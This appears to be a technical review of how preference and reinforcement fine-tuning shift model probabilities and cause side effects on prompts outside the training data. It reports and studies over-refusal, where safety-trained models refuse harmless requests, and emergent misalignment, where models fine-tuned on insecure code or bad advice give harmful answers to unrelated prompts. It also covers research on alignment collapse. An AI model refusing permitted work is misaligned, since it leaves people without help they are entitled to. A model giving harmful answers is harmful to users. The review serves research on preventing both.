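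The reinforcement-learning method GRPO samples a group of the model's answers to each question. It weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The weight applies equally to every token in the answer, so GRPO also pushes down the probability of the correct steps in a wrong solution.

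Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that this training sometimes raised the probability of correct answers very little, or even lowered it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, a broader term than Razin and colleagues' because it also includes gains below a small threshold.

To measure the effect of a single step, they restored the original parameters before each mathematics question, took one GRPO step on eight sampled answers, and recorded the average change in the log-probability of the correct ones. When they repeated the test without the negative updates, the log-probability of the correct answers rose several times as much on many questions.

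The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd prime numbers below 30. A wrong solution listed the primes correctly but then left out 29 when counting them, giving eight instead of nine. Some answers marked wrong had the correct result in the wrong format.

A score that extends Razin and colleagues' theorem to groups of answers predicted many of these questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it identified 5 of the 10 questions with the smallest gains out of 57, while random guessing would find about 2. Deng and colleagues then applied the same idea to single tokens. Their negative token hidden reward (NTHR) scores token j of a wrong answer by its total harmful influence on the correct answers:

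s_j = Σ α · (h⁺ₖ · h⁻ⱼ), summed over every position k of every correct answer.

This score keeps the coefficients α that CHES sets to 1. Training weakens or removes a token's negative update if its score is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the correct answers influence one another, which the paper compares to local elasticity. In the one-step tests, removing the negative updates on these tokens increased the gain of the correct answers on every question. Removing the same number of random updates helped only modestly, so the score does identify tokens whose negative updates limit the gain.

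The effect on accuracy was smaller. These are average scores, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and training data | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
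| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

All five averages improved, but they give very small benchmarks the same weight as large ones. Almost all of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain came from two competition sets, AIME (where one question is worth 3.3 points) and AMC (where one is worth 2.5). Its scores fell on two of the other three benchmarks.

Lazy displacement occurs even though GRPO trains on fresh samples, so Ren and Sutherland's on-policy remedy for squeezing doesn't prevent it. Both co-wrote the paper on lazy displacement. Low probability may still contribute. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that use search tools. In its theorem, the harm to correct answers grows both when the wrong answers are unlikely and when their features resemble those of the correct ones.

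### Losses designed to prevent displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the penalty meant to keep the model close to its reference. DPO's penalty is based on the function f(t) = t · log t, where t is an answer's current probability divided by its reference probability. This function is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, not at t = 1.

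The low point matters because the DPO loss depends on only two answers per prompt. Pipano and colleagues prove that the loss would be the same if the penalty covered only those two answers. Under that narrower penalty, if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward, the best policy moves probability to unseen answers until both answers in the dataset are at or below 37% of their reference probability.

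They therefore require a function whose minimum is at t = 1 or higher. They also require its slope to go to minus infinity as t approaches zero, which keeps the loss computable without a separate reward model. They choose f(t) = ½(log t)², which gives a loss called SquaredPO. SquaredPO works like DPO with β divided by t, so β doubles for an answer whose probability has halved.

SquaredPO stops pushing the rejected answer down much sooner than DPO does. If β is 0.1, the preferred answer is unchanged and the rejected answer has fallen to 2% of its reference probability, SquaredPO has almost stopped pushing the rejected answer down, while DPO still pushes with 81% of its initial strength. SquaredPO also limits how much the preferred answer can gain. Once that answer is more than e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as at the start, training pushes it back down. A 100-token answer reaches this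 point with an average gain of only 0.01 in log-probability per token.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with preferred and rejected summaries. They report that SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO. Some of the reduction may come from making smaller changes to the model. They prove that a low point below 1 can cause displacement, but not that moving it to 1 prevents every fall in the preferred answer's likelihood.

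Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, instead add a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two answers:

λ · (log [(π⁺ + π⁻) / (π⁺_ref + π⁻_ref)])².

Each π here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which keeps long answers from dominating. Suppose three possible answers, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain only a preference for B over A. If training lowers A to 0.2 and B to 0.25, the preference is satisfied because B is now more likely than A, but C, which is not in the data, rises to 0.55. If A falls to 0.2 and B rises to 0.5 instead, the penalty is zero and C stays at 0.3.

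Im and colleagues also found that DPO changed most tokens' log-probabilities by less than 2.5 in either direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the log-probability of the token that fell most in each answer typically dropped by about 10, making that token about 22,000 times less likely. A few outlier tokens therefore account for much of the displacement. With the penalty, the log-probabilities of these tokens fell much less, while the distribution over all tokens hardly changed.

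They explain this by noting that the gradient of a token's log-probability is inversely proportional to its probability, so unlikely tokens dominate. This overstates the difference, because the gradient of the probability itself also shrinks as the token becomes unlikely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits never exceeds √2 in length, and it is at least 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5. A very unlikely token's gradient is therefore at most about three times as long as that of a token with a probability of 0.5.

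For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they report relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline, and more than 9% on general benchmarks. Their version of DPO also averages log-probabilities over length in the main loss, so a comparison with standard DPO doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "Yes" with a leading space. They call it catastrophic when those answers are much worse. They don't claim that catastrophic cases are common, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following, where a prompt has many acceptable answers. In mathematics, only a few answers are correct, so almost any displacement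 does harm.

Whether a drop in the preferred answer's probability is a problem also depends on where the answer came from. Developers usually want an answer to become more likely if it comes from a human expert or a stronger model they want to imitate. But if it is only the better of two mediocre samples, its probability should fall as the model learns to produce better answers.

The outlier tokens help explain how a model can improve while its preferred answers become less likely. Suppose a 100-token answer contains one awkward word, and training teaches the model to choose a better one. If the awkward word's log-probability falls by 10 and the other tokens' stay the same, the exact answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely, even though the model would write almost the same text. The same fall would be harmful if the word were "not" or the first word of a refusal.

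A rise in the preferred answer's probability isn't a reliable sign of improvement either. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without negative updates, it averaged 39.84% on benchmarks, compared with 41.14% for ordinary GRPO. Yet in the one-step tests, correct answers had often gained more probability without negative updates. To find out whether displacement was harmful, developers need to sample answers from the trained model and check what replaced the preferred ones.

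## Side effects on prompts outside the training data

Developers fine-tune a model on thousands of prompts, but users send it millions of others. Training can change the model's answers to those too, for example by making it refuse a harmless request. According to the one-step formula, such a side effect should be large when the other prompt's gradients are similar to those of a training prompt (a large K) and the prediction on the training prompt is still far from its target (a large G).

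Suppose training teaches a model to refuse a harmful request, and its first token can only begin a refusal or begin an answer. The log-odds of a refusal are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of an answer. On the harmful request they rise from −3 to 3, which takes the probability of refusing from 5% to 95%. If K is a fixed multiple of the identity matrix for each pair of prompts, the log-odds on any other prompt rise by 6 times its relative similarity, which is its similarity to the harmful request divided by that request's similarity to itself. For harmless prompts that start with log-odds of −4, the results are:

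| Relative similarity | Rise in log-odds | Probability of refusing before | Probability of refusing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 2% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2% | 3% |

A model that always picks the most likely token would refuse only the prompt with a similarity of 0.8. A refusal has also become about nine times as likely on the prompt with a similarity of 0.4, but a test that only counts refusals would miss this.

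### From one step to a whole run

The example keeps every similarity fixed. Forecasting a real run requires at least the stable ranking of similarities that Ren relies on. It also requires the direction of the influence, which the norm of K omits.

A forecast of how training will affect a prompt outside the training data must add up the influence of every training example, because some examples have opposite effects. Safety training, for instance, usually mixes refusals with ordinary helpful answers, and the two can have opposite effects on whether the model refuses a harmless prompt. The gap between the model's prediction and the target for each example also changes during training, partly because the examples influence one another.

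A change in log-probability matters to users only if it changes what the model writes. This is easiest to check for refusals, since most begin with one of a few phrases. Someone must also choose which prompts to check, because the formula gives a score for any given prompt but doesn't produce a list of the prompts at risk.

### Why safety training makes models refuse harmless prompts

Over-refusal means refusing harmless prompts, such as "How to kill a python process", that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reproduced it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but the three models refused more than 20% of the harmless look-alikes in XSTest, a set of hand-written test prompts.

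The paper also tracked the total probability of a list of refusal phrases. The probabilities for a harmful question about "terminating people" and a harmless one about eliminating jobs at a company rose and fell together during training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability reached about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

The prediction gap can explain why refusals spread at first to ordinary prompts, even though ordinary training examples outnumber refusals by 20 to 1. On an ordinary example, the gap for a refusal token is that token's current probability, so ordinary examples hardly push refusals down while the model almost never refuses. At a refusal probability of 10%, 20 ordinary examples push the refusal logit down with a strength of 20 × 0.1 = 2, compared with at most 1 upward from one harmful example, before weighting by similarity. The ordinary examples therefore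 begin to counteract refusals only after refusals have spread to them. They have less effect on a harmless look-alike if it is more similar to the harmful prompts.

To measure similarity, the paper computed K at the first token for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. It divided the norm of K for each pair by the norm for the observed prompt paired with itself. The average ratio between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. The formula's explanation of over-refusal depends on this pattern.

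However, the measurement covers only the tokens with the highest logits at each prompt, so it may miss refusal phrases on prompts the model rarely refuses. The look-alikes were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another. A high value therefore doesn't by itself show that training will make the model treat a prompt as harmful, though the matching refusal curves strengthen the evidence.

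### Separating the prompts before safety training

If similarity causes over-refusal, reducing it before safety training should help. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tests this with a short contrastive stage, which trains the features in a middle layer on 250 XSTest look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts while the later layers stay frozen. The loss pushes the features of a harmful prompt and a look-alike apart if their cosine similarity is above 0.25, and pulls the features of two prompts of the same kind together if theirs is below 0.75. This stage takes less than a minute, and ordinary safety training follows.

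The table gives results in per cent. The figures for harmless prompts are averages over four benchmarks, excluding XSTest because it supplied training prompts. The win rates come from a language model that compared each model's answers with those of the ordinarily trained model.

| Model | Training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary safety training | 78 | 72 | 50.0 |
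| | With look-alikes added | 78 | 77 | 50.1 |
| | After the contrastive stage | 88 | 81 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary safety training | 72 | 95 | 50.0 |
| | With look-alikes added | 78 | 95 | 49.9 |
| | After the contrastive stage | 88 | 94 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 82 | 93 | 50.0 |
| | With look-alikes added | 82 | 91 | 49.7 |
| | After the contrastive stage | 92 | 91 | 46.0 |

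The contrastive stage led models to answer 10 to 16 percentage points more of the harmless prompts, with little or no loss of safety. The paper reports two OR-Bench scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 83% in the main results and 93% in a comparison of training lengths. The table uses the lower score, which is closer to the 80% to 85% that the same model reached after shorter or longer contrastive training.

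The larger models' answers became somewhat worse, and Llama's accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by 5 and 6 points. An existing method that edits a refusal direction inside the model matched the contrastive stage's 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, but its answers won only 35.7% of comparisons, so the contrastive stage offered the better trade-off.

Adding XSTest prompts directly to the safety training data helped much less, so exposure to the look-alikes can't explain most of the gain. The paper also found that the similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially after the contrastive stage, while other similarities changed little. However, it measured this on XSTest prompts, and the contrastive stage had trained on all of XSTest's look-alikes. Measuring K on the other benchmarks would show whether similarity also fell where the model had to generalise. A contrastive stage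 with randomly assigned labels would also be a useful control, because it would change the features by a similar amount without separating the two kinds of prompt.

The paper's proof doesn't fill this gap. It is meant to show that a weighted inner product of the features is an upper bound on the norm of K, so that pushing the features apart must reduce K. But the decisive step shows only that the norm and the inner product are both at most some third quantity, which doesn't imply that the norm is at most the inner product. The case for the remedy therefore depends on the measurements.

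Training can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. This can happen when developers fine-tune it on harmless-looking data or, as Razin and colleagues found, when they train it on pairs of similar refusals.

### Emergent misalignment as a harder case

A developer could guess many of the prompts affected by over-refusal from their wording, but this is much harder with emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Researchers have since produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and career advice.

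Betley and colleagues found by testing trained models that training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. Others measured the gradients only afterwards. In one of the controls, the user's prompt said that the insecure code was for educational purposes, and training on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. The text of the answers alone is therefore a poor guide to the side effects of training on them.

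In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the gradients from these two datasets in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on them. He took gradients with respect to the weights of one attention projection and subtracted the mean gradient before computing cosines. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Since the answers were identical, the difference must come from the prompts.

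The two datasets could still train the model in nearly the same direction. Suppose every gradient is (10, 1) in one dataset and (10, −1) in the other. Their cosine is 0.98, so a step on either dataset would have nearly the same effect. If we subtract the overall mean, (10, 0), the cosine becomes −1. So if Giordani subtracted a mean taken over both datasets, negative cosines between them were almost inevitable. His result is good evidence that the prompt changes the gradient in a consistent way. But he compared one training set with another, so his result doesn't show whether insecure code has gradients similar to those of harmful replies to "I am bored".

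### Which bad examples do the most damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions. A judge model rated about 45% of the answers as misaligned. The researchers combined the gradients of all the answers into one, giving misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs so that features common to both would tend to cancel. They scored each training example by the cosine between its gradient and this combined gradient. They also computed scores with an approximate influence function.

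They tested the scores by retraining the model on part of the data, with 12 random seeds for each selection. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% that the influence function scored highest lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% it scored lowest raised the rate to almost 55%. Scoring by plain gradient similarity gave a difference that was only slightly smaller. When they trained on a tenth of the data at a time, the lowest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points below that of a random tenth, and the highest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points above it.

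This is the best evidence that gradient similarity is relevant to emergent misalignment, because the scores predicted what happened in new training runs. Paulo and colleagues found the same kind of difference in Qwen and Llama models. Using a harmfulness classifier to choose which bad advice to remove was less effective than using the scores, so the scores measure more than general harmfulness.

However, Paulo and colleagues computed the scores at the end of training, taking both the gradients and the sampled answers from the already misaligned model. They therefore identified the responsible examples after the fact and did not forecast that career advice would affect other subjects. A forecast would use gradients from the original model and harmful answers written in advance.

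Their results also provide little evidence about the prediction gap, because cosine similarity ignores a gradient's length, which depends on the size of the gap. They tried each example's loss as a predictor, but it did poorly. Since the loss roughly indicates the gap, this suggests that the gap alone can't identify the most damaging examples in such a uniform dataset.

### Do shared features explain it better?

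Another explanation for emergent misalignment is that training on bad advice strengthens features the model already uses to represent a harmful character, or persona, and these features then affect its answers on every subject. This explanation is compatible with gradient similarity, because shared features can explain why the gradients are similar. In the model with frozen features, K is the inner product of two feature vectors, so a feature that is strongly active on both bad career advice and a harmful reply makes K larger. The useful comparison is between the predictions researchers can make from each explanation.

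In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the gradient of a test answer's loss, which ordinary influence functions use, with the gradient of the model's activation along a chosen direction, such as one that represents "evil". The resulting score estimates how much training on an example would strengthen that concept. To compare it with ordinary influence functions, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retrained. On all four datasets, choosing examples by concept score changed how "evil" the models were more than choosing them by ordinary influence functions. A much simpler score, the inner product of an example's activation with the concept direction, was often about as good as an influence function. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for the influence function.

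The advantage may be smaller when all the training data are harmful. Kowal and colleagues mixed misaligned and harmless examples in equal parts, so a method could do well just by telling them apart. In a similar mixture, Paulo and colleagues found that the harmfulness classifier changed the misalignment rate about as much as an influence function. Concept scores also require a direction for the unwanted trait, so developers must know which trait to look for.

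Giordani provides more indirect evidence for shared features. He compared the activations of the instruction-tuned model with those of its pretrained version, on insecure code and on toxic replies. One of the main directions in which they differed was very similar for both kinds of text. But instruction tuning could shift activations in the same direction on almost any text, so the comparison needs harmless code and harmless replies as a control.

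### Measurements made before fine-tuning

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) comes closer to forecasting side effects, although it uses activations instead of gradients. Before fine-tuning two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the researchers recorded the models' activations on the training and test prompts. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations. After fine-tuning, test prompts with more overlap showed shifts more like those on the training prompts.

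In the middle layer, a curve based on the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in this resemblance, compared with about 3% for random directions. It explained only 26% in the last layer, and only 25% in the middle layer when Zhang and colleagues averaged activations over all the prompt's tokens instead of using the last one. These results are for changes in activations, so even the best one doesn't show that overlap can predict which prompts will get harmful answers.

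A separate test used a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. This method did not compare the questions with the training data, and it needed scores from an already fine-tuned model on some questions to predict the rest. It can show that some questions are more vulnerable than others, but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

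Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, and found that the better it learned this data, the worse its overall alignment tended to be. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, training loss and alignment score had a correlation of 0.84. No schedule gave much better alignment without a higher training loss. If developers already know that a dataset causes this damage, they could therefore use early results from a run to estimate how much worse it will get.

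### How a side effect can start at zero

A prompt can show no influence at the first step and still change greatly by the end of training. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0, and its tendency to refuse harmful requests depends only on b. We fine-tune it on two harmless examples. The prediction on one is a, with a target of 1, and the prediction on the other is b − a, with a target of 0. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, steps on both examples together give:

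| Step | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.027 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 |

The one-step forecast wrongly predicts that refusals won't change, because the gradient at the start has no component along b. Raising a creates an error on the second training example, and correcting that error raises b. The forecast misses this because the second example's error is zero at the start. K stays constant throughout because the model is linear. Including the influence between the two training examples would correct the forecast.

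Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse this problem for safety training in general. They assume that safety depends mainly on a small set of sensitive directions in the parameters, and that the fine-tuning gradient g initially avoids them. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by approximately

−t · g + (t²/2) · H · g,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term stays out of the sensitive directions, but the second can enter them, because H determines how the gradient turns as the parameters move. The movement into these directions then grows in proportion to t². Since the starting model is assumed to be at its safest point, the harm grows with the square of the movement, or t⁴. Doubling the training time makes the harm 16 times as large. If the first gradient already pointed in a sensitive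 direction, it would be 4 times as large.

The theorem applies only early in training, and only if the second term enters the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues did not measure whether it does, because the calculation requires too much computation for large models. Their claim that this damage is inevitable therefore depends on an untested condition.

They did test a simpler score, which measures how much a model's total weight change overlaps with the sensitive directions. In two small models with all weights trainable, the score was higher for most datasets that damaged safety than for benign ones. With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. This null result matters because Paulo, Kowal and Zhang and their colleagues all used LoRA in their experiments on emergent misalignment. Developers also can't compute the score before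 training, because it uses the finished weight changes.

### What developers can forecast

A one-step forecast is most useful when developers know which prompts and answers to check. For over-refusal, they can collect harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and calculate how the first updates would change the probability of common refusal phrases. Because the similarities between examples stayed fairly stable during safety training, the initial ranking of these prompts by predicted change may still be informative later. The final refusal rate is harder to forecast because it also depends on how strongly the ordinary training examples counteract the increase in refusals.

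Emergent misalignment can appear on an almost unlimited range of prompts, and harmful answers have no standard opening. A developer could still write harmful answers to a few hundred varied questions and use gradients to estimate how training on each dataset would change the probabilities of those answers. To test this forecast, researchers would need to record it before fine-tuning, then compare it with the actual changes after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. The comparison would show how many steps ahead the forecast stays accurate. To forecast further, developers would have to recompute the gradients at later checkpoints, when some side effects may already have appeared.
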